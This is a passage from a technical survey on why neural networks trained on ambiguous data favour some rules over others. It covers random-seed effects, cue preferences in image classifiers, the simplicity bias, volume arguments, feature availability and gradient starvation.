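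The researchers were searching for oddities, and among so many measurements some agent was bound to be unusual in some way. Agent-439's preference is still real, since it held across 1,000 mazes. How often training produces such an agent is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the rate is 1 in 512, someone who trains ten agents has a 2% chance of getting one like it, and would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance.

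The experiment does not isolate the effect of random initialisation on these differences, because the seed determined both the network's initial weights and the mazes it trained on. Even with identical mazes, the initial weights would affect the training data, since an agent's early moves determine which screens it learns from.

### Seeds in larger models

Similar variation appears in networks that do not act in an environment. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. On ordinary test pictures, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it was 2.4 points, with an average accuracy of 19.7%. A network's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones.

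They also tested a shortcut in BERT, a language model that is usually pre-trained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a specific task. They pre-trained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They then compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between the gap in these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession was only 0.3 in some models and as high as 0.7 in others. All the models did about equally well on the task, so the training data did not require them to rely strongly on gender.

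Such differences could be noise in the bias test. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found large variation in several gender-bias benchmarks and attributed it to the benchmarks' small size and poor test items. This explanation is less convincing for the BERT models, because D'Amour and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same pre-training run tended to resemble each other in their reliance on gender, which random measurement error would not produce.

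If the seed matters this much, a finding about one trained network may not hold for another trained the same way. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 BERT models in *The MultiBERTs* so that researchers could separate the quirks of one model from the effects of the training procedure. Each model had its own initial weights and order of training examples.

PolyPythias does the same for models that generate text. It contains 50 pre-training runs, ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was largely stable, and models of the same size reached similar accuracy. The only two outliers were seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) identifies the same two by comparing the probabilities that the models assign to text.

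These two outliers differ from Agent-439. Their training went wrong, with sudden jumps in the loss (the error that training reduces), and their accuracy fell, so anyone monitoring the usual scores would have noticed. Agent-439 was fully competent, and only an unusual pair of objects revealed that it was different. The stable accuracy of the other 48 models does not show that they learned the same rules. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between models with different seeds settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement is probably guesswork, since many of the questions are hard for such small models.

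### Initial weights or the order of the data

To separate the two effects of a seed, an experiment must vary one while holding the other fixed. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The networks had to judge strings of brackets, and two rules fitted all the training strings. One required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also required the brackets to be properly nested. The conflict test used strings such as "))((()", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are wrongly nested.

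For every combination of settings, Li and colleagues trained networks with five sets of initial weights and three orderings of the data. The initial weights and the data order affected which rule a network followed about equally. Changing either one alone often moved the score on the conflict test by at least ten percentage points, and in the most extreme cases by more than 90, but did not change accuracy on ordinary strings.

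Other studies find a similar balance, although they measure performance rather than which rule a network follows. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of a 300-million-parameter language model's final loss was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both should have given about 0.0105. Each figure comes from five models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that either source can produce most of the variation by itself.

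Initial weights that lead to good results in one training run may not do so in another. *The FID Lottery* (2026) examines an image generator, where varying only the initial weights reproduced about 67% of the usual spread in quality between seeds, and varying only the random noise used in training reproduced about 77%. But the same initial weights could rank among the best three with one combination of data order and noise and among the worst three with another.

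The evidence for larger language models has a recently discovered flaw. PolyPythias also includes models meant to differ from the original only in their initial weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, inspected the saved files and found that the weights did differ at step 0, but by step 1 the original model's weights had replaced them, so the models had in effect all started from the same weights. This undercuts comparisons that rely on them. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, compares PolyPythias runs described as differing only in initial weights, finds them highly consistent, and suggests that data order may matter somewhat more. If those are the released models, their consistency is no evidence that initial weights matter little.

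Tang and colleagues trained replacement models with different initial weights. They were studying subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's preference, such as a fondness for dogs, by training on number sequences that the teacher generated. In 47% of runs where the two models shared initial weights but not data order, the student came to favour the teacher's preferred animal more than any control student did. When they shared data order but not initial weights, the figure was 16%. This suggests that initial weights have a lasting effect on these models. In a second family of models, however, the figure was higher for sharing the training text (48%) than for sharing initial weights (37%), so neither factor always matters more. The experiment measures how easily one model influences another, which is only indirect evidence about the rules each has learned.

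Fixing both parts of the seed may not be enough to reproduce a model. Tang and colleagues retrained the original 160-million-parameter model with the same initial weights, data order and version of the training code, but on 8 graphics processors instead of 32. This changes the order in which the processors add numbers, and the tiny rounding differences can accumulate. Preferences passed between the copy and the original only about as strongly as between models trained with different data orders.

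How much the seed matters also depends on the other settings. In the bracket experiment, every one-layer network trained with weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) learned to count, and every two-layer network with the strongest weight decay leaned towards the nesting rule. The seed made a large difference in settings where neither rule had such a clear advantage. It seems to have mattered little in CoinRun, where every run learned to go right, and in the coloured-shape experiments of Scimeca and colleagues, where the ranking of cues stayed stable across initialisations. It can matter more in grammar. Li and colleagues also trained 79 language models with identical settings to turn statements into questions, and the models divided between a rule based on word order and one based on sentence structure.

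## Colour, size, shape or orientation: a choice between equally good cues

In the coloured-shape experiments of Scimeca and colleagues, the random seed made little difference to which cue a network used, so something more systematic than chance decides the choice there. To find the cause, they built training sets in which every cue predicts the label perfectly, so that a network could not prefer one cue for being more predictive. They then looked for an explanation in the space of all the weights a network could have.

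### Four cues and three kinds of network

Each picture shows one simple object on a black background. The object's colour, size (or scale), shape and orientation are the four cues, and its position varies at random. Each cue has three values, so there are 3^4 = 81 kinds of picture. The training set contains only three of them, in which all four cues change together, as in the nine-cell grid.

After training, Scimeca and colleagues tested the networks on all 81 kinds. For each cue, they calculated the share of answers that matched the label the cue would give. A network that goes only by colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each other cue.

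The researchers trained three types of network, each from ten sets of initial weights. The first was a plain feed-forward network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The second was ResNet20, a convolutional network with 20 layers. The third was a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to each other. Colour was by far the strongest cue for all three, with scores near 100%. The feed-forward network and the transformer ignored the other cues, while ResNet20 made some use of scale, less of shape and least of orientation. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, scale became dominant and the order of the rest did not change.

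Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, using two categories each for ethnicity, gender and age. All three networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, then on age. The researchers suspect the networks were using skin colour. The result is worrying because the training labels did not favour ethnicity over the other two cues.

No single cue fully explained the networks' answers on faces, and the researchers suggest that the networks also used some cue that nobody had labelled. A mixture of the three labelled cues could also produce similar results. A network that took a majority vote among them would get every training picture right and score 75% for each cue in the test.

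### Three probes of the loss surface

Suppose each possible setting of a network's weights is a point on a map, and the height of the ground there is the loss. Settings that fit all the training pictures lie at the bottom of valleys. Some of them make the network rely on colour and others make it rely on orientation, and Scimeca and colleagues wanted to compare the ground around the two kinds.

Ordinary training would hardly ever produce a network that relies on orientation, so the researchers trained networks on all the kinds of picture, labelled by orientation alone. They did the same for each of the other cues. A network trained this way also classifies the three ambiguous kinds correctly, so it is a valid solution to the original task.

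They first measured how flat the loss surface was around each solution, by moving away from it in random directions and recording how fast the loss on the ambiguous pictures rose. In ResNet20, the surface was wide and flat around the colour solution, but narrow and steep around the orientation solution. On faces the difference was milder and didn't match the order of preference. The surface was steepest around the gender solution, although networks were more likely to learn gender than age.

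Flatness also depends on how a network's weights are scaled, not only on the function it computes. In many networks, one can multiply the weights going into a unit by ten and divide the weights coming out of it by ten without changing any output, but this changes how steeply the loss varies around those weights. For this reason, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, warn that one must define flatness with care.

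The flattest solution here was the one that used colour, which does well on new data only if the designer meant colour. It can therefore be a counterexample to the popular idea that flat solutions do better on new data than sharp ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes counterexamples of another kind, sharp solutions that do well on new data.

For the second probe, Scimeca and colleagues took a trained network, randomly changed its weights, and trained it again for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The size of the change needed to make the network stop using its cue roughly measures the solution's basin of attraction, the region from which training leads back to that solution. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after very large changes. The others gradually switched to colour as the changes grew. From widest basin to narrowest, the order was colour,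 shape, scale, orientation. On faces, the order was ethnicity, gender, age, though the retrained networks did not settle clearly on any cue.

The width of the colour basin partly repeats the original finding. A large enough change leaves little of the old solution, so retraining is much like training from scratch, which leads to colour anyway. The order of the other three cues by basin width is more informative, but it matches the networks' preferences imperfectly. Shape has a wider basin than scale, yet ResNet20 relied more on scale than on shape.

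The third probe used paths. Given two solutions θ₁ and θ₂ that follow different cues, the researchers looked for a curve of the form

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ_m + t²θ₂, with t running from 0 to 1,

and adjusted the middle point θ_m until the loss on the ambiguous pictures stayed near zero all the way along. Every network on such a path fits the training data, so somewhere along it the network must switch cues without any loss of accuracy in training. The switch generally happened once and quickly. On the path from colour to orientation, the networks went by colour until very near the orientation end. On the path from ethnicity to gender, the ethnicity part was longer.

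Scimeca and colleagues take this as a sign that colour solutions are more abundant. The evidence is weak, because the path is a single line through a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights. Colour solutions could take up most of that line and still fill very little of the space around it. The path does show that no barrier of high loss separates the two rules, so training could in principle drift from one to the other.

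### How small a network can learn each cue

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preferences by complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print "01" 64 times, but the shortest program that prints the record of 128 coin tosses is usually not much shorter than the record itself. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so researchers use substitute measures.

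The relevant measure for each cue is the complexity of the simplest model that labels the pictures by that cue. The researchers used the number of parameters as a proxy for complexity. They trained ResNet20s of different widths on one cue at a time and recorded the smallest one that mislabelled fewer than 1% of the training pictures.

| Cue | Order of preference | Order of basin size | Parameters needed |
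|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | More than 273,000 |

The ranking is intuitive. On a black background, any single lit pixel shows the colour. Scale roughly corresponds to the number of lit pixels. Shape depends on how the lit pixels are arranged, wherever the object is. None of the networks tried was large enough to memorise orientation.

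The order by parameters agrees exactly with the order of preference, but with only four cues, two unrelated rankings would agree by chance one time in 24. The measure also looks coarse, because each of the first three figures is almost four times the one before, which is about how much a network's parameter count grows when its width doubles. Scimeca and colleagues estimated complexity only for the simple shapes, so we can't tell whether ethnicity is the simplest of the three cues in the photographs.

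### Why simple rules might take up more room

Scimeca and colleagues connect complexity to preference using a result that Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to neural networks. A network with randomly chosen weights computes some function from inputs to outputs, and many settings of the weights give the same function. P(f) is the probability that a random setting gives the function f. This is the volume of f, the share of the weight space it takes up, with likelier settings counting for more. The comparison of surfaces with lines in the informal post about CoinRun rests on the same idea, but P(f) can be measured.

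Valle Pérez and colleagues did so for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Some functions turned up again and again, whereas the same one would practically never turn up twice if all were equally likely. A curve that fits the counts well puts the frequency of the most common function at about 1.1%.

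All the common functions were simple. The researchers mainly estimated complexity using Lempel-Ziv complexity, which depends on how many distinct pieces a compression method needs to build up the list of answers. They also tried other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function. These measures correlate but are not identical. For example, a list that alternates between yes and no is as mixed as possible if you only count the answers, but it compresses very well.

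The theoretical claim is an upper limit:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0, a function of complexity 20 has a probability of at most 2^(−20), about one in a million, and one of complexity 30 has a probability of at most 2^(−30), about one in a billion. Ten extra units of complexity lower the limit by a factor of 1,024.

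For the limit to apply, the rule that turns weights into functions must be simple and nonlinear, and many weight settings must lead to the same function. Valle Pérez and colleagues add that the argument implies any bias in such a system will follow this pattern, but does not prove that the system is biased.

Upper limits alone do not show which of two functions is more probable. In the example, the simpler function might have a true probability of 2^(−50) and the more complex one 2^(−31). Both values are within their limits, but the complex function would be about half a million times more likely. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) notes that there is no matching lower bound, and *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) reports that many simple patterns have low probability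 in practice.

Functions drawn at random typically lie close to the limit, and the 2019 paper argues that functions far below it have a small combined probability. The limit is therefore a good guide to what random sampling will mostly produce. But it may not predict whether a network will go by scale or by shape, because either of those two rules could lie far below the limit.

Parameter counts cannot be put directly into the formula. With a = 1, the difference between 1,200 and 4,600 parameters would lower the limit by a factor of 2^3,400, a number with more than a thousand digits. ResNet20 would then be very unlikely to give scale any weight. A smaller a would shrink this factor, but Scimeca and colleagues did not estimate a, so their counts can only be used to rank the cues by complexity.

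### What ambiguous training data do to the volumes

Adding training data to this picture is easy. Throw out every setting of the weights that gets a training picture wrong. Any two functions f and g that survive keep their relative volumes:

P(f | data) / P(g | data) = P(f) / P(g)

Suppose the parameter settings that go by colour take up a thousand times as much volume before training as those that go by shape. Both rules fit the training data, so the ratio is the same among the settings that fit, and more pictures of the same ambiguous kinds don't change it. If training picked at random from the settings that fit, one could work out the odds between the two rules from the untrained network.

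Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* that the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the seven-input network, the probability of each function fell roughly as 2^(−K), so the two effects nearly cancelled. A random network was about as likely to compute a function at one level of complexity as at another.

A network biased towards simplicity therefore won't necessarily learn the simplest rule. In the nine-cell grid of colours and shapes, "go by colour" could be more likely than any one of the 62 rules that mix the two cues, but less likely than all 62 combined. This distinction also matters in counting arguments about the motives of AI systems.

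### Simple by which measure

The size of the smallest ResNet that can learn a cue depends not only on the cue but also on what ResNets can represent compactly and which solutions training can find. Saying that trained ResNets tend to adopt colour because small ResNets can learn it therefore comes close to saying that ResNets tend to adopt cues that are easy for them to learn.

Ebtekar and colleagues make a more general version of this objection. Any preference can be made to look like a preference for simplicity by choosing a suitable description language. Suppose a network goes by colour in seven training runs out of eight and by shape in the eighth. A code that uses one binary digit for "colour" and three for "shape" gives the more common outcome the shorter description. Saying that the network prefers simple rules would then add nothing to the observation that it usually goes by colour.

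The parameter counts are less open to this objection. Scimeca and colleagues measured each cue on its own, and the ranking could have come out differently. Counts from ResNets also correctly predicted the order in which the feed-forward network and the transformer chose cues, with colour first and scale next once colour was gone. The charge of circularity is partly right, because parameter count is a relative measure, but the three architectures evidently have enough in common for a measure taken on one to work for the others.

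The evidence from the seven-input network is cleaner because Lempel-Ziv complexity can be calculated without reference to any network. There is no equally neutral way to measure the complexity of "the colour of the object" in a photograph.

### Does training find the rules with the most volume?

The argument so far concerns weights drawn at random until they fit the training data. In practice, networks are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this with a few examples at a time. Gradient descent could easily favour some solutions out of proportion to their volume.

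Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained a network a million times to tell even from odd handwritten digits and recorded how it labelled 100 test pictures each time. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label these pictures. They compared how often training produced each labelling with an estimate of how often random weights that fit the training data would produce it. The estimate used a mathematical approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

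The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under both methods. For the most common labellings, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other networks, other data sets and several variants of SGD, and concluded that most of the inductive bias is there before training starts.

This is strong evidence about ordinary test pictures. But the 100 pictures came from the same source as the training data, so two networks that rely on different cues could count as having learned the same function. A factor of ten, though negligible compared with 10^30, would also matter a great deal in determining whether a network relies on scale or shape.

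In a 2025 study, Mingard and colleagues went further by changing the bias itself. In networks whose units apply an S-shaped curve called tanh, drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakens the preference for simple functions. The researchers trained such networks on 64 of the 128 inputs in the seven-input problem and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with the weaker bias did much worse. They tended to find functions more complex than the target, while networks with the stronger bias tended to find simpler ones. The researchers could predict what training found fairly well by multiplying the volume at each level of complexity by a term for how well functions at that level fit the data.

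Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. That was not enough to outweigh the enormous number of complex functions. However, wider initial weights also change where training starts, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the volumes from the effect of the starting point.

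Other studies find a larger role for gradient descent. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used small networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings fit all the training pictures and how well those settings do on new ones. For their basic network on handwritten digits, the typical setting that fit 30 training pictures got 28.5% of new pictures right, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 training pictures, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap shrank with more data in most of their comparisons, which may explain why earlier studies that used few examples reached the opposite conclusion from those that used many.

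Pakman and colleagues suggest that when data are scarce, the weight settings that fit them vary widely and gradient descent reaches untypical ones. As data accumulate, the remaining settings become more alike. It is unclear which case an ambiguous training set resembles, because however large it is, the settings that fit it can still classify every red square differently. The volume of weight space that each cue's solutions occupy might therefore be a poor predictor of which cue the network learns, even with plenty of data. This remains a guess, since none of these experiments put two cues in conflict.

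Theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. It proves that most weight settings that fit the data also generalise well when the network is deep compared with its width, but not when it is wide compared with its depth. In the wide case, good performance requires gradient descent.

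Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think it is probably false that the chance of training reaching a solution is strictly proportional to the solution's volume. They find it reasonable that volume determines which basin training ends up in, but not the exact spot within it. They also found that networks that had overfitted their training data, and so did badly on new data, sat in smaller regions than networks that did well. They estimate that the chance of randomly drawing weights that behave nearly the same as those of one small language model, Pythia 31M, is one in 10^360,000,000. No one could measure volumes this small by random sampling, so claims about them always rest on an approximation.

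### The curve inside each unit

If simple functions take up more of the weight space, something about the architecture must cause this. Much of the evidence points to the activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input to produce its output. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) examines untrained networks with random weights. With ReLU, virtually all of them computed simple functions, and neither larger weights nor more layers changed this much. With tanh, the functions stopped being simple when the weights were large. Mingard and colleagues saw the same contrast in the seven-input problem, where widening the range of initial weights barely affected the bias toward simple functions in ReLU networks. A preference for simple functions therefore depends on parts that designers choose, such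 as the activation function, and is not a property of all neural networks.

In that case, designers should be able to change it. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search for activation functions suited to particular tasks. For image classification, the best ones it found were nearly identical to ReLU and to GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU. For several other tasks, it found activation functions that performed better by making complex functions more likely.

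In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to more than 6,000 small language models. They replaced the usual activation functions with adjustable curves, each defined by 64 points, and inserted such a curve into the layers that relate words to one another. They tuned the curves on one set of texts, then froze them and trained new models from scratch, so that only 128 numbers passed from the first stage to the second.

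Models with curves tuned for their own data learned faster or ended up better on all seven data sets. Curves tuned on mathematics questions made models worse than the standard design at ordinary language and code. Curves tuned on language did about as well as the standard design on mathematics. Tuning on texts with scrambled word order produced poor curves, so the benefit does not come from word frequencies alone. The better-suited models also appeared to have wider basins.

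These measurements show how well a model predicts text or answers questions, but not which of two equally good rules it learns. Still, if 128 numbers can change which data a model learns easily, they could plausibly change which cue is simple for it to learn.

This affects how to interpret the agreement between the three architectures in the coloured-shape experiments. Scimeca and colleagues concluded that the common cause must lie in the cues, since such different networks ranked them alike. The networks differ greatly in how their units connect, but much less in activation function. The feed-forward network used ReLU throughout, as does ResNet20 in its standard form, and vision transformers normally use GeLU. The shared ranking may be due as much to these similar activation functions as to the cues themselves. Repeating the experiment with tanh and large initial weights would be an easy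 way to test this.

Another possible explanation of the same ranking does not involve volumes. A large network probably learns a cue sooner if a tiny network can memorise it, and the first cue learned may then keep the network from learning the others, as moving right may have done in CoinRun.

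## A reliable feature against an easy one

Every cue in the coloured-shape experiments predicted the label perfectly. In most training data, some features are more predictive than others, and the most predictive one may not be the most available, meaning the easiest to learn. A network can then come to rely on the easier feature because it learns that feature sooner. A model with two weights shows how this happens.

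### Two features and two weights

Suppose that two hidden features, z₁ and z₂, both equal the label y in every training example, where y is either +1 or −1. A linear model receives a·z₁ and z₂ as its inputs, so with a = 3 the first feature arrives three times as large. The model's output is

f = w₁·a·z₁ + w₂·z₂

and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so every step moves w₁ a times as far as w₂. Throughout training, therefore, w₁ = a·w₂. The first feature contributes w₁·a = a²·w₂ to the output and the second contributes w₂, a ratio of a² to 1. The size of the input counts twice, because it speeds up the growth of the weight and then multiplies that weight in the output.

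With a = 3 and a squared-error loss, training ends at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1, which gives f = 0.9·z₁ + 0.1·z₂. This equals the label on every training example. When the features disagree in a test, with z₁ = +1 and z₂ = −1, the first outweighs the second by 9 to 1 and the output is +0.8.

"Go by z₁" and "go by z₂" are equally simple rules, so simplicity can't explain this preference. Volume explains part of it. When a = 3, about 80% of the normally distributed random weights that give every training example the right sign follow z₁ in a conflict, while gradient descent from zero always does. When a = 1.01, only 50.3% of the random weights follow z₁. Gradient descent still always does, even though z₁ contributes just 50.5% of the output and z₂ contributes 49.5%. A conflict test can therefore show a complete preference in a model that uses both features almost equally. With large random starting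 weights, the result would depend partly on chance, because training never removes the part of those weights that doesn't affect the output on the training data.

### Features that are sometimes wrong

Hermann and colleagues studied features that sometimes predict the wrong label, using artificial data in which they could set predictivity and availability separately. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the "core" feature, the more predictive of the two. Each number is drawn from a bell curve with mean y·μ and standard deviation 1. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which its number has the same sign as the label, which is 90% when μ = 1.28 and 85% when μ = 1.04.

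To set availability, the researchers multiplied each of the two hidden numbers by its own amplification factor α, then multiplied a random list of 100 numbers by the result. Each hidden number had its own random list, and the network received the sum of the two scaled lists. Only the ratio of the two amplification factors matters. In other experiments, they made the core feature harder to extract by passing it through several layers of a random network.

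After training, they tested each network on 900 points covering all combinations of the two features. Let A_s be the share of answers that match the sign of z_s, and A_c the share that match the sign of z_c. Their measure of reliance on the shortcut then amounts to

reliance = |2A_s − 1| − |2A_c − 1|

which is +1 for a network that goes only by the shortcut and −1 for one that goes only by the core feature. Some reliance on the shortcut is sensible, since a less reliable feature can still add information. The researchers therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance minus that of the best possible classifier.

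The standard network had eight layers of ReLU units and trained on 3,200 examples. When both features were right 90% of the time, it relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification of the shortcut, it relied more on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive. One example network had a bias of 0.53. In a typical setting of this kind, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature, while the best classifier would give the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. Deeper networks were more biased in this setting.

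Linear networks showed little bias, whereas a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to create a clear one. The two-weight model in the a² calculation is also linear, but it kept its 9 to 1 ratio because its features never disagreed during training, so no error remained to correct it. In Hermann and colleagues' data, each feature is wrong at least 10% of the time, often when the other is right. Errors on these examples keep changing the weights until the balance between the features fits the data best.

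A linear model can undo any amplification by giving the larger input a smaller weight. For example, if two features are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the best linear rule gives them equal contributions whatever the value of a. With a = 3, the ratio of their contributions starts at 9 to 1 and moves towards 1 to 1 during training. The a² ratio holds at the start of training and persists only if the features agree on every training example.

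Nonlinear networks are trained on the same separating examples but stay biased. A plausible reason is that a linear model can reduce its remaining errors only by changing the relative weight of the two features, while a nonlinear one can also bend its decision boundary around the exceptions. The experiments do not separate this explanation from others.

### Large circles and watery backgrounds

In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image and used the two hidden features to set their colours. When both colours were equally predictive, ResNet-18, a convolutional network, relied more on the colour of the larger object. With a circle four times the size of the square, it relied too heavily on the circle's colour even when that colour was less predictive.

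The researchers also used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from land birds. The bird indicated the right label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where the bird and background indicated different labels fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Networks trained to predict which celebrity portraits were labeled "attractive" also relied too heavily on smiles.

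It would be circular to say that networks overuse the background because it is more available, since their overuse is the only evidence so far of its availability. Hermann and colleagues therefore altered the pictures, and found that networks relied more on the bird when it was larger or when the background lost patches, colour or fine detail. This supports the availability account, though some of the changes may also have made the background less predictive. For example, any classifier would find it hard to tell a small grey patch of lake from a field.

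### Why some patterns come first

The neural tangent kernel extends the two-weight calculation to large networks. A training step on one example changes the outputs for other examples because the network uses the same weights for all of them. The kernel K(x, x′) measures how strongly a step on example x′ affects the output for example x. In very wide networks, the kernel hardly changes during training, so one can calculate the course of training from the initial kernel.

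For the two-weight model, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = a²·z₁·z₁′ + z₂·z₂′

With a = 3, two examples that share only z₁ have a kernel value of 9 − 1 = 8, and two that share only z₂ have a value of −9 + 1 = −8. So what the model learns from one example carries over to examples that share the more available feature, even if the other feature differs.

For a larger network, mathematicians split the outputs into patterns that the network learns independently of one another. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ, which sets how fast the network learns it. With a squared-error loss and learning rate η, the fraction of a pattern still unlearned after time t is e^(−ηλt). By the time training has removed 10% of the error in a pattern with λ = 1, it has removed 61% of the error in a pattern with λ = 9. Patterns defined over all possible inputs, rather than only the training examples, are called eigenfunctions.

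Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to analyse networks with one hidden layer, for features that almost never err. They measured how sensitive the learned function is to each feature's amplification. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. In a ReLU network, which one is larger depends on the sign of

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where a is a feature's amplification and μ rises with its predictivity. If the features are equally predictive, the network is more sensitive to the more available one. A less predictive feature can also come out ahead, provided its amplification makes up for its smaller μ.

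The result for linear networks is compatible with the a² ratio. The linear function in the theorem weights each feature by a²μ, which gives exactly that ratio when the features are equally predictive. The sensitivity measure does not detect this because, in the linear case, the rescaling it considers multiplies the whole prediction by a constant, which does not affect the measure. The ReLU result is delicate, since the difference appears only in the ninth derivative and the proof relies on an approximation to the kernel. The experiments are stronger evidence that nonlinear networks favour available features.

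### Gradient starvation

A head start matters more if learning one feature also slows the learning of others. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. It arises readily with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For a choice between two labels, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to

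1 / (1 + e^m)

where m is the margin, the amount by which the output favours the right label. At the start of training m is about 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised m to 5, the factor is 0.0067, little more than 1% of its starting value. The example then has almost no influence left with which to teach the network another feature.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, which opened a gap just wide enough for a straight line. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimisation method did not restore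 the curved boundary.

They define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength, in a simplified network whose kernel stays fixed. "Strength" here combines predictivity with availability, as Hermann and colleagues point out, so the theorem can't show which of the two causes the starvation.

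Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the margins small, restored the curved boundary. This is good evidence that large margins had stopped the network from learning the vertical coordinate. But starvation can't be the whole explanation, because in the two-weight model the a² ratio holds for any loss that depends only on the output and the label. It also holds with this penalty, which changes the two weights in the same proportion, a to 1.

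Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* for linear networks trained on data with exceptions. As the penalty becomes very strong, the network's decision boundary approaches the one squared error would produce, which can still lean towards the shortcut.

### Shortcuts in clustered data

Lim and colleagues treat training data as a set of clusters. Most examples belong to clusters where the shortcut works, such as waterbirds on water, and a few belong to clusters where it fails. In a linear network, directions that point towards the clusters with more examples have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner.

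How fast the network learns a direction does not settle how much weight it ends up with. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the final weight for cluster k has the size

π_k·m_k / (V + π_k·m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero and V is the average variance within clusters. Suppose one cluster has 90% of the examples and another has 10%, with both centres at distance 1. If V = 0.1, the final weights are 0.9 and 0.5. If V = 0.001, they are 0.999 and 0.990. The majority's advantage therefore lasts only when the examples within each cluster are scattered. Moving a centre further from zero always raises the eigenvalue, but beyond a certain point it lowers the final weight, just as a linear model gives an amplified input a smaller weight.

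Lim and colleagues found the same pattern in a pretrained ResNet-18. On Waterbirds and on celebrity portraits, labels based on the shortcut matched the patterns with large eigenvalues better than the true labels did. They identified these shortcut labels from the trained network's answers, so the result explains the network's choice after the fact.

A simple rule covers the start of training, when the easy feature is also less reliable. In the idealised network of *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the shortcut initially grows faster than the core feature if and only if

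β_s·(2α − 1) > β_c

where the β's are the strengths of the two features and α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. If they agree in 95% of examples, the shortcut needs only 1.11 times the strength of the core feature to get ahead. If they agree in 60%, it needs five times the strength.

### A proof for a harder rule

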